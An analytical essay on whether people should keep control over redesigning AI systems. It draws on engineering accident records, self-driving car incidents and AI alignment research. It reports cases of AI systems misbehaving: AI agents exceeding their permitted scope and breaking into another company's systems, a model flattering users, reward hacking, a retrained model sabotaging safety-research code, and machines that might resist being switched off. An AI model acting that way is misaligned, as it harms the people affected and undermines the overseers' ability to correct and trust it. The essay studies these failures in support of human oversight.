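Researchers who studied high-reliability organisations, including those that run nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids, identified five habits. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises them:

- They assume that there are failures they have not seen yet, and they study near misses.
- They use people with different backgrounds to challenge simple explanations.
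- They keep a small group who always know what the system is doing.
- They practise improvising together.
- They let anyone with the relevant expertise make decisions, and let anyone halt operations.

The first of these habits guards against complacency, the second against blind spots and the third against being out of the loop.

Evidence that these practices prevent accidents is suggestive at best. Researchers chose the original organisations for their good records, and organisations with bad records may have had some of the same habits. According to Paul Scharre, whom Dietterich cites, the US Navy adopted the practices on its Aegis cruisers after one, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, but such accidents are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. There is better data from hospitals. In 2007 Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe found that nursing units with more of these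 habits went on to report fewer medication errors and falls. Such units should be more willing to report mistakes, so the true difference may be larger. Still, good managers or better staffing could explain both the habits and the results.

Dietterich wants people and AI systems to develop these habits together. The AI would watch for anomalies and near misses, combine several different models so that no single error is decisive, and send each problem to the person best able to handle it. It would also monitor the human team for complacency and overconfidence, and it would have the power to halt operations.

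Dietterich thinks organisations should not use AI where they can't achieve high reliability. Police in South Wales tested face recognition at 15 events, where it produced 234 correct matches and 2,451 false alarms. Staff in a control room could check each alarm, but an officer facing someone who might be armed could not. He tested none of his proposals. One of them, which halts work whenever it detects overconfidence, could raise so many false alarms that people would ignore it or switch it off.

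In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) apply ideas from organisation theory to groups of AI agents. They count a principle as useful if it raises average performance on a set of tasks above a baseline. Average performance is easy to measure but unsuitable for high reliability, because a disaster in one run out of a million would hardly affect it.

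### Approving changes in advance

Some AI products need frequent updates, and a regulator that reviewed every one would delay useful repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in 2022. In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks makers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

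Suppose a program looks for strokes on brain scans. Regulators could approve a plan that lets the maker retrain it for a new model of scanner, as long as it still finds at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. This would involve regulators in the redesign, but they would approve a range of changes once instead of each change separately.

This arrangement gives experts time to think without turning them into monitors. But it depends on the test in the plan. If the test scans include no children, an update could make the program worse for children and still pass. A plan can also cover only changes that somebody foresaw. If the program fails because of a condition nobody anticipated, the remedy will probably fall outside the plan, and the maker will have to go back to the FDA. No published study seems to have compared how well devices with such plans perform against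 devices whose makers apply for each change.

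## Do AI systems fail in the same way, and who has repaired them?

A stroke program trained on adults can fail on children because they differ from the patients in its training data. This mismatch, called distribution shift, is the closest AI equivalent to leaving a design envelope. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has written down a trained system's envelope, and because some AI systems fail in ordinary conditions.

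### An envelope nobody wrote

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program. In machine learning, they build a network with adjustable numbers, called weights, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network answers most of a large set of examples correctly. No one has written a rule for recognising a pedestrian, so no one can look up which pedestrians the network will recognise. Developers can describe the training pictures, but they can't tell from that description which differences from those pictures will affect the network's answers.

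*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) gives examples from the vision systems of the time. A motorcycle lying on the road after a crash might not register as a motorcycle. A system could fail to recognize a lane marking partly covered by snow or a stop sign partly hidden by leaves, though a human driver would easily fill in the missing part. Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples of the conditions that caused the failure. Cummings doubts that they can keep doing this, because each new sensor and condition needs its own data. Vision systems have improved a lot since 2021, but more data still helps least with conditions that rarely occur.

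Ordinary testing can easily miss such a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 1,000 upright pedestrians and half of those lying on the ground. If only one pedestrian in 10,000 in the test data is on the ground, the overall miss rate is

0.9999 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00105

This is almost the same as for a detector without the weakness. If the detector is then used at accident scenes, where one pedestrian in 20 is on the ground, it misses about 2.6 per cent of pedestrians, or 25 times as many.

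The right answers can also change while the pictures stay the same, which is called concept drift. *Revising human-systems engineering principles* gives the example of a system that relies on old data and labels a school as a weapons facility. The article recommends a new maintenance workforce to check that the data still match the world. Other data are wrong from the start, and a study of ten major datasets found that 3.4 per cent of labels, on average, were errors.

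Developers can search for failures deliberately. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers chose disturbances to make a trained system fail. The researchers found failures that random disturbances would almost never have produced, so a system trained in a noisy environment can still have catastrophic weaknesses. Attackers can search in the same way, but most recorded failures were accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy counted eight incidents involving malicious intent among the 92 then in a public database. The database contained only reported cases, so the true proportion may differ.

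### Good at the wrong thing

The pedestrian detector has a failure of ability, because it can't do what its designers wanted. In a failure of objective, the system performs well at something they didn't want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. On average, it scored about 20 per cent more than human players, without finishing the race. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that a program like this doesn't know it is breaking the rules. It is doing what its designers specified, as the robot in the lava problem would.

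A system can also learn the wrong objective from a correct score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. A change in conditions exposed this failure, whereas the boat program failed in the game it had trained on.

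The argument for keeping people in charge of redesign assumes that AI systems will meet unanticipated conditions. A wrong objective is a separate reason to redesign a system. It may be harder to notice than a failure of ability, which usually lowers a score or causes a crash, because the score can go up when the objective is wrong.

### Tempe, 2018

Uber allowed its test cars in Tempe, Arizona, to drive day or night at up to 45 miles per hour, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The car that killed a woman on 18 March 2018 was within all of these limits, according to the NTSB, so the crash happened inside the written design envelope. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, and the software's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB adds, however, that the software could predict such a crossing if it consistently classified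 someone as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next few seconds, the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her movements, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that she was in the car's path. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. After that, it could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. It hit her at 39 miles per hour. By a rough calculation, braking hard throughout those 1.2 seconds, under the limits Uber later adopted,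 would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 miles per hour.

Haug and colleagues call this case an overlooked known, and the NTSB's evidence supports them. Four signs on the median warned against crossing there, which suggests the city expected people to try. A later count found 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road in 24 hours, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and ordered an internal and an external review. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the redesign. The software now kept the record of an object's movements when it reclassified the object. It no longer waited a second before responding to an emergency, and it could brake hard to soften a collision it couldn't prevent. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. It had previously disabled this system, partly because the two companies' radars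 used the same frequencies, so it moved its radars to another frequency. It put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring the operators' attention.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. In the simulation, the software identified the woman as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This test was necessary, but passing it is weak evidence about other dangers, since the engineers already knew what the software had to detect. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour. It sold the self-driving division in 2020.

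### San Francisco, 2023

At Cruise, the automated intervention itself caused harm. After a collision, a Cruise driverless car could either stay put or pull over out of traffic. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked hard but also hit her. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath.

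A Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise says an error in the car's map contributed, because the car failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car had also failed to detect where she was. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise estimated that a dangerous collision of this kind would recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so on those figures the chance of the problem showing up at least once was between 5 and 39 per cent. Driving more miles was therefore an unreliable way to discover it. Somebody would have had to think of the case where a person is on the ground after a collision, and test for it.

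The investigation took about three weeks because the circumstances were so rare. Engineers searched old driving data, ran simulations and changed the collision-detection software installed on 950 systems. Cruise said a car with the new software would have stayed still.

The company handled its regulators much worse. A law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with one regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the day after the accident. Cruise's staff played a video and waited for questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody at Cruise mentioned the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

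The law firm, which worked for Cruise and its owner General Motors, did not interview the officials. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later. Regulators may have the final say over a redesign, but they depend on the company for information about the failure.

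### San Francisco, 2025

Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The cars handled the outage at first, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But by early evening they were sending requests faster than staff could answer, and cars stood waiting in the road.

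A queue like this builds quickly. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars normally send 20. If an outage raises requests to 90 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After an hour, each new request has 1,800 ahead of it and must wait half an hour.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, based on Waymo data cited by city officials. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but some cars may have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once spent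 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo knew about dark traffic signals, and its method for handling them had worked in smaller outages, but it had not provided for so many cars needing help at once. The whole fleet relied on the same remote workers, so one event overwhelmed that safeguard for every car.

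Waymo suspended the service and brought the cars back in waves. Its main redesign reduced the human role by letting the company notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, after which the cars don't need to request help at dark signals. People who used to approve individual crossings now make one decision about the outage, which is similar to Manheim's proposal for limits that people can reset. Waymo also promised better training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

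It is hard to judge whether the cars are now safer. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution, and it hasn't published how often a remote worker stopped a car from making a mistake. At a hearing in March 2026, it also declined to say how many remote workers it had for each car.

### A model that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and told angry users they were right. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later, then restored the previous version over about a day.

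OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked helpful. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

This was a failure of objective. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, so they had no score to support their concern. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. People were in the loop in the sense that they approved the change to the design.

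OpenAI recovered by restoring the old version. For the redesign, it added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even without clear measurements. In August 2025 it reported that its next model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6 per cent of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5 per cent before. Some users then complained that GPT-5 was cold. OpenAI made it warmer and gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. Reducing flattery had also changed something people liked, and they disagreed about how much warmth was too much.

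### The pauses of 2026

Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded their permitted scope in a security test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later published an independent investigation.

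OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describe what the company did next. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had exceeded its limits again on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer.

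OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The tests measured the relevant behaviour, and OpenAI acted on the results before the public had used the model, whereas it withdrew the GPT-4o update after release.

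These decisions were interventions. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which leaves open what it will redesign. It could retrain the models to stay within their limits, or strengthen the systems around them to make the limits harder to exceed. The second approach is closer to ordinary engineering, but it depends on finding the gaps in those systems before the agents do.

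### Repair without a broken part

An engineer strengthening a bridge can identify the weak beam, and Uber's programmers could identify the rule that discarded the record of the woman's movements, but nobody at OpenAI could identify the weights that made GPT-4o flatter people. Retraining is a form of redesign in which people supply examples or scores, an algorithm makes small changes to many weights, and tests show whether the behaviour has improved.

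The same weights affect many behaviours, so changing one behaviour can change others. In a simplified example, a model has only two weights, a and b. When a user states an opinion, the model's tendency to agree is a if the opinion is true and a + b if it is false. Before retraining, a is 0.9 and b is −0.1. The developers want the model to stop agreeing with false opinions.

| | a | b | Agreement with true opinions | Agreement with false opinions |
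|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Retrained on false opinions only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Retrained on both | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the training examples contain only false opinions, the standard algorithm changes both weights equally. The fault disappears, but the model also agrees much less with true opinions. Including true opinions in the training prevents this, but developers have to think of doing so, and in a model with billions of weights they can't list everything that might change. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a similar trade-off in image recognition, where training a system to resist tampering makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures.

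Retraining can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original model never did. The effect almost vanished when the researchers kept the same code but changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a class.

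A repair may also work only in the conditions that the developers tested. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. It started to misbehave in other ways, and in 12 per cent of runs it tried to sabotage code for safety research. The researchers then gave it standard safety training based on ordinary conversations, after which it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent. If they had tested it only in conversation, they would have concluded that the repair had worked.

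A different repair worked better. During training, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model kept cheating, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

Retraining can also be quick and require little data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that had become hostile after training on flawed code and retrained it on secure code. After 120 examples, it no longer gave any misaligned answers in their test. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model that grew stronger when it was misaligned, and strengthening or weakening that pattern changed the model's behaviour. Faults in trained models can therefore sometimes be located. But these researchers had created the fault deliberately and knew what to measure, while the OpenAI staff responsible for GPT-4o had neither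 advantage when users began to complain about it.

AI did some of the work in these experiments. Betley and colleagues had another model grade the answers, so they could check far more of them than people could have read. Anthropic's automated researchers have proposed the retraining methods themselves. The published accounts of the driving repairs mention simulations but no AI that suggested a change.

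## Does the record support keeping people in the loop to redesign AI?

People are "in the loop" here if they control changes to a system's design. The record strongly supports people keeping the power to stop and change AI systems. It supports human approval of some redesigns but not all, and it gives little reason to insist that people do the redesigning themselves.

### The premises one by one

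The argument for keeping people in the loop began with the claim that unintended failures mostly come from unanticipated conditions. That claim is too strong for engineered systems in general, but the argument requires only that such conditions sometimes cause failures.

The next premise was that a system is poorly suited to repair itself after failing under a condition outside its design envelope. This is true of most of the systems in the record. It matters most when the failed system would judge its own repair by the same mistaken belief or goal that caused the failure. But a second machine may not share the fault, in which case the premise gives no reason to prefer a human repairer.

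The weakest premise is that people are better placed to do the repair, which depends on what they are compared with. On Flight 232 and Voyager 1, people could do things that the failed system could not. AI agents beat people at removing unwanted behaviours that were measured by a score, in a contest that favoured the agents, but did badly at open-ended research. Both findings about agents date from 2026 and rest mainly on one model, so they may not hold for long. No study seems to have compared people with machines on failures that nobody had described beforehand, which is the comparison needed to test this premise.

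Few people would dispute the last premise, that AI systems will also meet unanticipated conditions. If anything, it understates how often they will need redesigning, because they can fail in ordinary conditions too, as GPT-4o did when it flattered users in everyday conversations.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the premises are about who is good at repairing systems and the conclusion is about who should have control. An accountant may be better than you at deciding how to spend your money, but that doesn't entitle him to decide. The argument needs a further premise that connects ability with control. That premise could be that whoever is best at repair should have control, in which case human control is justified only as long as people are the best. Or it could be that people are entitled to decide what happens to systems that affect their lives,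 even if they sometimes decide badly.

### Three versions of the conclusion

"People should stay in the loop" can mean at least three things, and they need different premises.

| Conclusion | What it needs | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| People must keep the power to stop and change AI systems | AI systems sometimes fail without correcting themselves, and people can sometimes help | Strongly |
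| People must approve each redesign | Reviewers catch enough mistakes to justify the delay, or people are entitled to a say in each change | In some cases |
| People must do the redesigning | People repair AI systems better than any available machine | Weakly, and perhaps not for long |

The case for people keeping the power to stop and change a system needs the least evidence. That power would be worth having even if machines did nearly all repairs better than people, just as a seat belt is worth wearing even for a driver with an excellent safety record. OpenAI was able to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day because it had kept the old version and the means to restore it.

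However, people can't keep the power to redesign AI just by deciding to. Russell argues that we can't count on switching a machine off, because a sufficiently capable one would foresee the attempt and prevent it. He thinks the underlying mistake is giving a machine a fixed objective. In "The Off-Switch Game", a paper he co-wrote, a machine has a reason to defer to people only if it is uncertain about its objective. A prudent designer would therefore also want a way to stop the machine that doesn't depend on its reasoning.

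People can also have the power to change a design without having a veto over every action. Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods argue that control should pass smoothly between people and robots, but they accept that a pilot may sometimes not be allowed to override software that keeps an aircraft within its limits, because there is too little time to react. Engineers can still rewrite that software afterwards.

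The word "people" is also vague. If one executive could stop and change the world's most capable AI system, people would still control it, but most people would have no say. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned both of humans losing control to AI and of power concentrating in a single person or company. A rule that guards only against losing control to AI could make that concentration of power worse.

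### Arguing from machines that could not reason

Almost none of the systems in the historical record could reason about their own design. The DC-10, for example, had no model of its own hydraulics, and Voyager 1 could not read its own manuals. Claude, by contrast, now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision. Past machines needed people to repair them, but it may be wrong to infer that future ones will.

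This objection succeeds against arguments that rely on the limits of machines, such as Alan Bundy's in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). Bundy thought the danger came from machines that were too dumb, because people trusted them outside their narrow areas of expertise. He expected automation to consist of many specialised systems, with people coordinating them and handling the cases none of them could. That forecast was reasonable when the best Go program couldn't play chess, but it looks much weaker now that a single language model can write security patches, design experiments and retrain other models.

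Bundy's practical advice has held up better than his forecast. He wanted AI systems to have a model of their own limits, so that they could detect when they had exceeded those limits and request human help. The two robotaxi failures in San Francisco show how useful that would be and where it falls short. The Cruise car misjudged its collision, so nothing prompted it to request help before it pulled over. A system's model of its own limits can be wrong for the same reason as its model of the road. Waymo's cars did request help, but too many did so at once.

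Other reasons for human control don't depend on machines being limited. A capable system can still check its work against a mistaken goal, and greater capability may only make it better at pursuing that goal. Murphy and Woods add that the law treats a robot as a product, so its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. They expect the question of who is responsible for a robot to remain important however autonomous robots become. This supports keeping people responsible for redesigns, though a company can be responsible for a change that none of its staff examined.

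The objection that past failures are a poor guide to future AI also applies to past successes. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that safety techniques which work on present systems may fail on more powerful ones and leave people with a false sense of security. A method for retraining today's models could have an excellent record for five years and then fail once models can recognise the test. Someone who doubts that the history of aviation applies to AI therefore has to doubt some of the evidence for automated repair too.

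### When machines are the better repairers

If machines become better than people at repairing AI systems, including after failures that nobody has described, requiring people to do the repairs would cause harm. For example, if people got 10 per cent of repairs wrong and machines 5 per cent, the requirement would double the number of bad repairs. The third version of the conclusion would then be false.

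Supporters of automated alignment research don't need to wait for that day. Agents can already try more methods in two days than a person could in months, at least on problems with a clear score, which frees researchers to work on problems without one. And if companies use AI to build new systems faster, people making repairs without AI will fall behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for continuing to build AI systems partly because they will probably be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously.

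Better average performance leaves two problems. First, an average can hide a weakness in rare cases, as with the detector that missed half of the pedestrians lying on the ground. A machine could get 99 ordinary repairs right and the most important one wrong. Second, automating the work removes people who do more than produce repairs. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that applies Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, points out that fewer people in research means fewer potential whistleblowers and less internal scrutiny. Small groups are also easier to corrupt or coerce, and more likely to make rash decisions that nobody challenges.

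Another reason to have people do some of the repairs is to maintain their skills. If Bainbridge's account of plant operators applies to engineers, those who only approve machine-written repairs will gradually lose the ability to judge them. A company could ask its staff to make a share of the repairs themselves, so that the people with the power to change a system still know how to do it.

### A test for human review

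Whether a person should approve a particular redesign is partly a question of cost. Suppose a machine proposes a repair that has a probability q of being wrong. A reviewer notices a wrong repair with probability h, which averts a loss of L, but the review causes a delay that costs D. Without review, the expected loss is q × L. With review, it is q × (1 − h) × L + D. Review therefore pays when

q × h × L > D

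In an example with invented numbers, the reviewer notices 60 per cent of wrong repairs, a wrong repair costs 1,000 and the delay costs 20. If 5 per cent of repairs are wrong, review averts an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30, which is more than the delay costs. If only 2 per cent are wrong, it averts an expected loss of 12, so the company would do better to skip the review. Review breaks even when one repair in 30 is wrong.

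As AI improves, human approval may well become a waste of time for routine repairs. But the reviewer's success rate is likely to change along with the machine's error rate, because developers will find it easiest to eliminate the mistakes that people can see.

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 repairs are wrong, and that reviewers catch the 30 obvious mistakes but none of the 20 subtle ones. As before, the error rate is 5 per cent and reviewers catch 60 per cent of mistakes. The next version of the machine makes 25 fewer obvious mistakes. This halves the error rate to 2.5 per cent, but reviewers now catch only 5 of the remaining 25 mistakes, or 20 per cent. At 1,000 per mistake, review now averts an average loss of only 5 per repair, well below the cost of the delay, while the 20 subtle mistakes still cost 20,000. Review can stop being worth its cost long before the machine is safe, because reviewers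 miss most of the mistakes that remain.

Reviewers can do better by concentrating on the repairs with the most at stake. Suppose a wrong repair would cost 9,100 in ten of 100 cases and 100 in the other ninety, which keeps the average at 1,000. The error rate is 2 per cent, and reviewers notice 60 per cent of mistakes.

| Policy | Expected loss averted | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
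| Review all 100 repairs | 1,200 | 2,000 | −800 |
| Review only the ten with high stakes | 1,092 | 200 | 892 |
| Review none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy here is to approve a tenth of the redesigns by hand. This requires someone to know in advance which repairs have high stakes, which is hard when a change can have unexpected effects. For example, retraining a model on flawed code made it hostile to people.

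### What the arithmetic omits

The formula assumes that reviewers never reject a good repair. Suppose they reject one good repair in ten, and each rejection causes a loss of 100 because the original fault stays in place longer. With an error rate of 5 per cent, these false alarms cause an average loss of 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.5 per repair, and the net gain from review falls from 10 to 0.5. If reviewers rejected slightly more good repairs, review would do more harm than good.

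It also leaves out what people learn by reviewing. A company that stops checking repairs will eventually not know whether 2 per cent or 5 per cent of them are wrong, and the two rates led to opposite answers above. Checking a random sample of repairs would estimate the error rate much more cheaply than checking all of them, although it would miss any mistakes that the reviewers can't recognise.

The formula leaves out legitimacy. San Francisco might reasonably want a say in how robotaxis behave during a power cut, even if its officials would not catch any of Waymo's mistakes. People may accept a risk they agreed to but resent a smaller one that a company imposed on them. This is a good reason for the public to control what AI systems are for, but a weak reason for it to approve every change. With medicines, voters elect governments that appoint a regulator to set standards and withdraw drugs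 when necessary, and they don't approve each drug themselves. Redesigns of AI systems could be handled similarly, with people deciding the purposes and limits and leaving most repairs to whoever makes them best.

### Buying time for people

Review might be too slow for a company that releases new AI systems every few months. To deal with this, people can either approve a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does with medical devices, or slow development down.

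Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, favours slowing down. He recalls that he saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He now thinks researchers have plenty to study, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. His main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with much the same access as employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying these evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

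In November 2026 he proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement "to make sure humans stay in the loop of AI development". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that regulators could also block a model they considered too dangerous.

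Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, though UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued.

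Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that self-improvement will take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, which he regards as optimistic. Six such waits add up to 84 days, far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. The engineering record also suggests that 14 days is too short. Cruise's engineers took about three weeks to investigate one collision, even though they already knew what had gone wrong. Boeing needed 20 months to redesign the 737 MAX and return it to service. Two weeks may be enough to run standard tests, but it is very little time to discover a new kind of failure. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, which seems fair.

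OpenAI's proposals deal with a different weakness in human review, that people may not understand what they are approving. More time doesn't help a reviewer who can't understand a change however long they study it. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI argues in an essay that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The company therefore wants to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the models.

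In terms of the review test, OpenAI wants to keep h above zero. It proposes to measure capability with perplexity, which tracks how well a language model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity is precise, but it doesn't show whether people can follow a model's reasoning or detect that the model is hiding something. OpenAI intends to use other evaluations alongside it, and these would probably have to provide most of the evidence on both points.

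Requiring developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient is close to requiring a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives reviewers an argument to examine, so they don't have to judge safety from the finished system alone.

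But the value of a safety case depends on how hard people try to find flaws in it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the danger was missing from the aircraft's recent safety case, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. Evaluators who don't work for the developer would have less reason to make that assumption.

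Both companies have commercial reasons to prefer common rules, and their proposals would leave them free to keep building more capable systems. Anthropic had also gone public less than two weeks before the November essay. Still, there is a good economic argument for shared standards. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did so without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

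Suppose that 15 of the 20 units of delay cost in the review test are business lost to competitors. If every company has to wait, that loss largely disappears and the cost falls to about 5. Review is then worthwhile even when only 2 per cent of repairs are wrong, since it averts a loss of 12. Most of that 15 was never a loss to society, because competitors gained the business that the cautious company gave up.

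Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a stop both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and the world would lose the benefits. A ban that every country obeyed would preserve human control better than a short wait. Whether other countries would obey it depends on international politics and can't be predicted from the history of repairing machines.

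### Failures that allow no second attempt

Every accident in the engineering record left somebody alive to investigate it. This is a serious bias if some AI failures could prevent any later repair, for example by killing everyone or permanently ending people's ability to control the systems. No such failure could appear in the record, however likely it was. Russell mocks the argument that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have.

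Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call irreversible and widespread destruction "ruin" and argue that ordinary cost-benefit tests don't apply to it. If ruin is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any benefit. They would therefore require anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of ruin to prove it safe, because evidence of harm would arrive too late to be useful.

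They also argue that small risks accumulate. If each redesign of an AI system has a probability p of causing ruin, the chance of at least one ruin in n redesigns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each redesign carries a one in 10,000 risk of ruin, 10,000 redesigns have a 63 per cent chance of ending in ruin. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the fatal mistakes reduces this only to 33 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent would require catching 99 per cent of them. Human approval is therefore far from sufficient by itself if the risk of ruin is real and redesigns are frequent.

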